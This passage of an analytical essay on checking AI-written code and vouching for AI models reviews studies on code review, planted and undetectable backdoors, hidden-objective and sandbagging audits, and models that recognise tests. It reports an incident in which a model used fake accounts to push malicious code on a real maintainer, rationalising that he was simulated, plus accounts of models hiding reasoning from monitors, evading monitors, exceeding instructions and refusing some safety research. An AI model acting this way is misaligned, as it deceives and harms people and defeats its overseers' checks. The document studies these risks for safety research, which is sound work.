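
Most reviewers dealt with the extra work by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Careful review didn't get faster either. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026.

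Review fell after the company raised its target, as one would expect if pressure makes people skip checks, but the spread of AI was also increasing the number of changes. The staggered comparison can't separate the effects of pressure and AI, because the shift to automated review reached all developers at about the same time, whether or not they used AI. The study therefore only describes how review changed across the company. The records also don't show how much damage a mistake in each change could have done, so nobody can tell whether reviewers mainly skipped harmless changes.

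Reviewers treated AI-written changes much like others. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. That is a small difference, given how much stricter reviewers say they are with AI code.

### Why faults did not seem to increase

If reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes, we would expect more faults to get through once they reviewed less. But reverts, which developers sometimes use to undo a faulty change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. Developers were a little more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, without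 spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

One explanation is that much of the lost review was dispensable. Before the order, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. If a reviewer only glances at a change and clicks "approve", the company loses little without that review. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the mistakes that people used to catch.

The other explanation is that the measures miss slow damage. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious mistake and developers soon notice half of these mistakes, so they revert 2% of changes. If the share with mistakes doubles to 8% but developers notice only a quarter, they still revert 2%. A change that makes a program harder to maintain may cause no trouble for a year, and developers may never find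 a backdoor.

The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of this code had been in use for less than six months when the data ended. For a typical developer, bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

The paper concludes that quality did not suddenly drop, but it can't rule out damage to security, reliability or ease of maintenance. It also warns that developers chose when to start using AI, and that the company may have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written. The company was unusually well suited to AI, with generous budgets and many new projects, so its gains in output are probably larger than most firms should expect.

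Both explanations fit the evidence. The company could learn more by asking experienced engineers to read a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed, and counting the serious mistakes.

### More code, but few more releases

Extra code can also pile up before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many current developers use AI without leaving a public record of it. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of AI tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases.

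The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing code and publishing it:

| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula below | Agents working alongside a developer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lines changed** | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| **Files changed** | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| **Commits** | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| **Pull requests** | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| **Projects worked on** | 14% | 13% | 26% |
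| **Releases** | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. A release needs code, but it also needs people to decide what to build, fit the pieces together, and review and test the result. Suppose it takes ten hours to write the code for a release and ten hours to do everything else. If AI makes writing ten times faster, the release takes 11 hours instead of 20, and the team can publish about 82% more releases in the same time. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the other work would still take ten hours, so the team could at most double its releases.

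Their model applies this idea to each stage in turn. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by X and people put in the same effort as before, the values they estimate give

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × X^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 1.30 times as many commits and, eventually, 1.09 times as many releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%. The predicted increases closely match the measured ones, but Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's values to fit those measurements, so the match does not test the model.

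At the middle stages, agents brought much larger gains than the same formula predicts. Demirer and colleagues suggest that agents also take over some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. If so, the weak link moves as the tools improve, which is some evidence against treating human limits as permanent.

The study doesn't measure review directly, so it can't show that review was the bottleneck. Agents often write wordier code, so the rise in lines of code exaggerates the gain in output. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra code was still merged.

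More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025 in three of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also finds faster growth in public software projects, but notes that this doesn't show how much of the additional software is usable.

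### Who reviews the extra code in open source

In a company, the same employer pays the person who writes a change and the person who reviews it. But in an open-source project, a stranger can have an agent prepare a pull request in five minutes and leave a volunteer to spend an hour reviewing it. If one in ten of these changes is worth having, the volunteers spend ten hours for each one they accept. The strangers spend almost none of this time, so they have little reason to check their changes before submitting them.

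AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to GitHub figures quoted in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). Scientific American reports that some projects are receiving more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their main developers' time.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 code reviewers, in open source and elsewhere, when an AI-written pull request deserves their effort. These appear to be the same group that described stricter standards for AI code. The reviewers wanted a limited change with a clear reason behind it, evidence beyond passing the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They didn't reject AI-written changes outright, but if these conditions weren't met, they were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to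 somebody else or reject it.

The paper calls the work a contributor leaves out "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do it instead. Respondents answered questions about imagined situations and reported their own habits, so their answers don't measure how many hours reviewers lose.

Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Afroz and others of 294 open-source projects. The researchers estimated that changes from one-time contributors were merged about 18% less often than they otherwise would have been. Some of the rejected changes may have been worse than what newcomers used to send, and tired reviewers may also have turned away some good ones.

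Projects have begun to protect their reviewers by limiting who can contribute. Treude and Baltes describe several examples. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser, takes code only from its own maintainers. OpenAI accepts no outside code for its Codex agent. GitHub now lets any project turn pull requests off.

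These rules save time, but they make it harder for a beginner to become a trusted contributor. They also might not stop an attacker as patient as the one behind the XZ Utils backdoor.

The evidence on whether reviewers are keeping up is contradictory. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, compared each client's periods of lowest and highest AI use. According to Treude and Baltes, it found that median time in review rose by 441.5% and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code.

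By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that review of agents' work had improved. The share of merged agent-written pull requests without a human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as the author, those changes had no independent review, and the result suggests the opposite.

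The records may also miss some reviews. Some developers now question an agent about its code and correct it before opening a pull request, or without opening one. Treude and Baltes point out that researchers who look only at pull requests would count that code as unreviewed. But an approval doesn't prove that a person looked at the code, as Bashi AI's records showed.

### Code quality over the longer term

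Studies that look beyond the first few weeks also disagree. In earlier work on Cursor, an AI code editor, He and other co-authors found that open-source projects sped up at first but their code became more complex over time. He and colleagues also cite research in which developers rewrote agent-written code more often than other code, and a study in which maintenance work fell increasingly on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

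However, they also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI's help than code written without it. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) likewise found no evidence of a broad decline in quality after open-source projects adopted AI.

In that study, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after adoption, but the total number of commits had fallen. If a project makes 20 bug fixes among 100 commits, and later 20 among 80, the share rises from 20% to 25% even though the number of fixes is the same. The number of problems that users and developers reported as bugs did not change meaningfully.

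These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a project's code can pass its tests and attract few bug reports while becoming harder to change. The added complexity seems the more worrying result, since reviewers miss more mistakes when code is complex. A team that saves time on review now could find later reviews harder. But the projects in these studies mostly used earlier tools, and nobody yet has several years of evidence on code that agents wrote almost entirely.

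### Where future reviewers will come from

People usually learn to review code by writing it, making mistakes and having someone more experienced explain them. If AI does the routine work that beginners used to do, fewer people may gain the experience to check the AI's output. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

In the simple version of their model, people gain experience from routine work and from practice, and lose a fixed share of it each year. Suppose a profession gains 100 units of experience a year and loses 10% of its stock to retirement and forgetting. The stock settles at 1,000 units, where the gains equal the losses. If AI takes over 60% of the routine work, the yearly gain drops to 40 units and the stock heads towards 400. After t years, it is

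400 + 600 × e^(−0.1t).

Experience falls to about 764 units after five years and 621 after ten. In the formula for the cost to verify, a check costs more when there is less experience. If wages stay the same, a check that costs $100 today would cost about $131 after five years and $161 after ten. A firm with a budget of $150 per check would stop checking after about eight years, even if the AI had not changed.

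An individual firm has little reason to prevent a shortage of experts. It saves a salary by not hiring a beginner, while the later shortage affects every firm. If it does train a beginner, a rival may hire that person away.

Some evidence suggests that AI can hinder learning. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, which are skills a reviewer needs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. But the experiments tested what people learned about one library, so they are weak evidence of what happens over a career.

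Beginners also seem to rely on AI more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. That study covers AI use up to the end of 2024. At the company He and colleagues studied, which used later tools, junior engineers gained about as much output as senior ones. The junior engineers may also have been learning more, or they may just have been producing more code that somebody else had to understand.

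Firms could replace some of the lost experience with deliberate practice. A trainee could look for faults that an instructor had planted in a program, much as pilots train in simulators, and AI could produce such exercises cheaply. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because AI can also learn a task from a simulation that reproduces it perfectly. Such practice could teach people what the profession already knows, but might not prepare them for failures that nobody has seen before.

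Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Most programmers can no longer read machine instructions, and they rarely need to, because compilers became dependable. If automated checks of AI-written code become as dependable, a shortage of human reviewers will matter much less. If they don't, firms can't fix the shortage quickly by hiring beginners again, because in the model rebuilding experience takes as long as losing it did.

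## Whether AI developers can vouch for their own models

If nobody has time to read all the code a model writes, a company could check the model instead and then rely on its output. Few customers can do this, so most take the developer's word. The developer has the model's learned numbers, or weights, as well as its training data and test records, but it can't look up what the model is trying to do.

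### Why the weights don't reveal a model's aims

Training starts from random weights. A program scores the model's output, adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring output more likely, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers don't write an aim into the model. Training keeps whatever weights produce high-scoring output, and models with different aims can score equally well.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. The agent may learn to write correct programs, or it may learn to pass the tests by any means available. The developer sees the same behaviour in both cases as long as writing a correct program is the easiest way to pass. The difference shows only when cheating becomes easier, which may first happen when a customer is using the agent.

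Developers can't vouch for a model by reading its weights, because each weight takes part in many calculations and each idea involves many weights. Researchers can identify some patterns of activity that match ideas, such as a city or a bug in a program, and change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. But they can't account for everything a large model computes. Finding a pattern for deception wouldn't prove that the model deceives people, because summarising a spy novel also requires the idea of deception. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who says the field has no reliable way to align AI systems with what people want, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

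### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Developers sometimes cannot rule out even a deliberate backdoor, as Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a client who pays a contractor to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals.

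If the client can only run the model, the contractor can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The backdoored model gives the same answer as the original unless the input carries a valid digital signature, and then it gives the answer the contractor wants. Anyone with the secret key can add a signature to an application by making tiny changes to its details. The theorem assumes, as most internet security does, that nobody can forge signatures without the key. If so, no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the two models differ. If a forgery takes 2^128 attempts, a billion computers each trying a billion inputs a second would need about ten trillion years.

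A client who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures. But in certain simple networks, the contractor can hide a backdoor by replacing the random numbers that training starts with with numbers that look random but depend on a secret. A client who inspects every weight and all the training data still can't detect the swap, assuming that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe. The NSA's constants for Dual EC posed the same difficulty, because rigged constants looked the same as constants chosen fairly.

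This stronger result covers networks with one layer of random features, which are far simpler than a language model. It also requires a dishonest trainer, and that particular trick fails if the client supplies the random numbers and can confirm that the contractor used them. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that when the right answers follow a simple enough mathematical rule, a client can correct a model's outputs without knowing whether it contains a backdoor, although nobody has such a rule for writing software.

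### What blind audits have recovered

Developers train models to behave well, but this training doesn't always remove bad behaviour a model already has. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors could survive standard safety training. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often similar behaviour arises by accident.

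Planted behaviours are also useful for testing auditors, because the people who planted them know what the auditors should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader scored wrongly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only put questions to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

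Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. According to the company's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, a clean result from an audit that catches 42% of such cases lowers that chance only to about 6%.

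Results since then have been mixed. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they don't admit to, such as secret political loyalties. Success in finding these behaviours depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them, and tools that worked well by themselves often did little to help an AI investigator. The most effective tools generated varied questions for the model instead of examining its weights.

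*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. Another team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Giving a model a little extra training on a correct example brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made them look as if they had also been underperforming deliberately.

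In all these exercises, somebody had planted a definite fault, or at least the auditors had good reason to suspect one. An aim that emerges in ordinary training might be vaguer and harder to recognise, but it might also be easier to find, since nobody would have trained the model to hide it.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Audits and tests are less reliable if the model recognises them. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and told researchers so.

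Suppose again that a developer begins with a 10% suspicion. A trustworthy model always behaves. An untrustworthy one misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, but never in those it recognises as tests. The model then behaves well in ten tests:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that an untrustworthy model passes all ten | Suspicion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 11% | 1.2% |
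| **90%** | 82% | 8.3% |
| **All** | 100% | 10% |

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, the developer needs roughly ten times as many tests to learn as much as it would from a model that recognised none. If the model recognises every test, the developer learns nothing from clean results about how it behaves elsewhere, however many tests it runs. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests because they detected them, although in that case the company had written the detection software itself.

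Recognising a test isn't a sign of bad intentions, and a trustworthy model may be just as good at it. Some models also describe real work as a simulation. A model that behaves well whenever it treats a situation as a test would then behave well in some real situations too, but one that might do harm when it treats a situation as simulated could harm real people.

### An attack on a real programmer

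In July 2026, UK AISI asked several models to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs involved the company's Claude Mythos 5, which attempted 43 runs in total.

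In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, much as somebody had done to the maintainer of XZ Utils. The maintainer Mythos 5 targeted didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

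AISI accepted part of the blame. It had left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, with no apparent solution. It also reports that AISI hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Even professional testers had relied on the training without checking it.

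AISI then tried to find out why the model had done it, and summarised the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

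After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model what it thinks is right is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do in the middle of a long task.

Mythos 5 often justified its behaviour by concluding that the maintainer wasn't real. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and warn that a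 monitor reading it may conclude that the model is harmlessly taking part in an exercise.

The replays really were simulations, so the model's conclusion was correct in them even though its reasons were bad. It may have picked up a clue that the researchers missed. The replays are therefore weaker evidence than the original incident, where the person was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, given that in one case a model thought so and was wrong.

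Six of the seven models in the replays, including some from OpenAI, frequently attacked after enough additions that they would call the attack harmful if asked. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, is a newer model and didn't attack, but it also reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because of this awareness.

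OpenAI has the same problem. It calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. When OpenAI tested whether models exceed their instructions on difficult or impossible tasks, Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Six days after publishing its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The November card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes more signs that the model knew about evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

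### Models that build and check other models

AI developers also rely heavily on their own unverified tools. Models write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A fault in one model could therefore affect the next through its code or training data, somewhat as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. Nobody has shown this happening with a harmful aim.

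Anthropic also uses its models to check each other. After some Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At five minutes each, one person would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million.

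Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be weak evidence of how well Claude would spot a different kind of incident.

Models are less useful for inventing tests, so people still have to decide what to look for. When the non-profit METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

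The laboratories' own controls have also failed. Judging by the headings Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers one case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored, and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. The company deserves some credit for disclosing these.

Other evidence is favourable. AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed case of sabotage, though two Claude models frequently refused to help with some of the research.

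### What an outside evaluator could publish

METR has seen more of the inside of a leading laboratory than most outsiders. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

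METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check most of the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, the race between developers makes verification harder, because the evidence that would convince outsiders would also help rivals go faster.

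The figures that METR could publish leave room for doubt. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of a standard index of benchmark scores, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

Anthropic did not pay METR, apart from giving it free use of its models, so METR lacked an ordinary auditor's reason to please a client. But Anthropic had invited METR and had no duty to submit to an audit. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. During the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

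Even this limited access showed outsiders something they would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty and described a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed.

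METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found that the company's own evidence didn't establish that conclusion.

### Employees who doubt that their models are safe to release

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to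 keep future models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous sources are hard to weigh. Mills doesn't say how many people make up "many", and worried employees are probably keener to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Still, these people know the models better than almost anyone else, and the companies didn't dispute their account of the tests when replying. Models under internal testing were also recently responsible for an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point about internal use.

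Some employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, doesn't think the company is cutting corners now, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He worries that even a careful company will eventually accept more risk to avoid falling behind, which is what the race models predict.

Competition doesn't always stop a developer from delaying a model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September, so the delay evidently lasted only weeks. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, AISI found a way round the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5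 and the broken state of government evals*, the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

### A buyer who distrusts the supplier's control

The US Defense Department has argued that a developer's power over its model is a risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept restrictions. The department then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

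In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier can retrain a model, change its instructions or withdraw it, and a customer who can't tell a model's aims from its weights may not notice a subtle change. This is a serious worry for an army that relies on the model in a war.

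The same concern applies to any other supplier, though. OpenAI can also retrain its models, and a company that never mentions limits on its models could still build them in without telling anyone. If control over the model makes a supplier dangerous, the department should want the same protection against all of them, such as running a fixed copy of the weights on its own machines. That would prevent later changes but wouldn't reveal an existing backdoor.

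A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can punish a company for what it says and also be right that the company has a worrying amount of control. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

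### When many organisations share the same faults

A model that is better than what it replaces can still leave everyone worse off when everyone uses it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). A small example with invented figures shows how.

Two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is any good. The firms choose in random order. A human recruiter ranks the good applicant top 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes. An algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is:

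| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 42.5% instead of 44%, without any malfunction or carelessness. If the first firm overlooks the good applicant, the second firm uses the same ranking again, whereas a second recruiter would have judged the applicants afresh.

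Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors much more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

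But a shared tool can be good enough to make up for this. If the algorithm ranked the good applicant top 80% of the time and second 10%, each firm's chance of hiring that applicant would be 45%, which is higher than with two recruiters. When users share a tool, one repair can also help all of them, as with compilers, and more people look for the same faults. Human recruiters aren't fully independent either, since many learned the same habits and prefer the same universities. So the case against relying on a few models depends on how much better they are, how similar the alternatives' mistakes would be, and whether users could cope with a failure that hit all of them at once.

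### Whether sensible delegation adds up to a loss of control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling or any company making an obvious mistake. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This lets people press for what they want by withholding their work, money or cooperation. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, institutions depend on them a little less.

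An individual company has little reason to resist. If it replaces its purchasing department with AI agents that are cheaper and better at the job, it keeps the whole saving and reduces humanity's bargaining power by too little to notice. As in the two-firm game, it bears almost none of that loss itself. A company that refuses may lose business to others that don't. The loss of bargaining power can also compound, because voters with less economic power may find it harder to get laws that protect them, and AI systems may increasingly shape the news and arguments that voters rely on.

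If AI systems faithfully do what their users want, people could tell them to prevent this. AI assistants could read every proposed law, explain to citizens whose interests it serves and help millions of people organise, which would give ordinary people more influence than they have now. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain why people with such good help would still fail to protect themselves. Their best answer is that a faithful assistant serves its own user, and each user may still gain by delegating while wishing that everyone else would stop. But people have solved similar problems with taxes and treaties, and good advisers might make this easier.

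People can also keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But governments that live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens have often treated them badly, though strong institutions built before the oil money arrives can help, as they did in Norway. Pensioners also live among workers whom the state still needs, and nobody knows how well pensioners' votes would protect them if the state needed almost nobody.

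Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely this outcome is, and a slow drift is hard to confirm or rule out early. Researchers could measure whether organisations that hand a task to AI can still take it back when they are unhappy with the results. If they regularly do, delegation is more like hiring a contractor than giving up control.

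## Making checks cheaper: tests, proofs and AI reviewers

An organisation doesn't need to know a model's goals if it can easily check everything the model produces. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, most people need several minutes of trial and error to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. But anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether or not the person who supplied it is honest.

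With a check like this, an unreliable producer wastes money but does little other harm. Suppose an agent gets a task right one time in 20, each attempt costs $2 and each check costs 10 cents. A correct result then takes 20 attempts and costs $42 on average, and no wrong result gets through.

The check has to be very good, however, because each failed attempt is another chance for it to accept a bad result. Suppose it accepts every good result and wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones. If 100 of 2,000 attempts are good, it accepts those 100 and 19 of the 1,900 bad ones, so about 16% of the results it accepts are wrong.

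### Tasks with an exact answer to compare against

Games companies usually sell only the compiled program and keep the source code. Some hobbyists rebuild the source by matching decompilation. They write new code, compile it, usually with the compiler the original developers used, and have a computer compare the result with the game. The new code must produce "the same exact binary as the original", according to a definition from decomp.dev that forum user bluesheep quotes.

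Reverse engineering a moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. Koebler reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) that by October 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra had made it so much easier that decomp.dev, which hosted tools and tracked progress, announced it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, said AI had broken the community side of the work.

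Nobody has to trust the agent that writes the source, because adding a backdoor to the game would change the compiled instructions and make the comparison fail. But a match doesn't show that the new source is easy to read, and it guarantees that the new version has all the old version's bugs.

Encounter also complained about people who used AI to rush out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games for other machines. These versions have different instructions, so there is no original file for them to match. The same models produced worse results on the same games where nobody could compare the output exactly with an original.

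For other tasks, it can take years to find out whether the work succeeded. Suppose a city has an agent design a barrier to withstand a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of no such flood in the first ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so a barrier that would fail is likely to have a perfect record over that time. Engineers can simulate the flood before construction, but somebody still has to judge whether the simulation resembles the real river.

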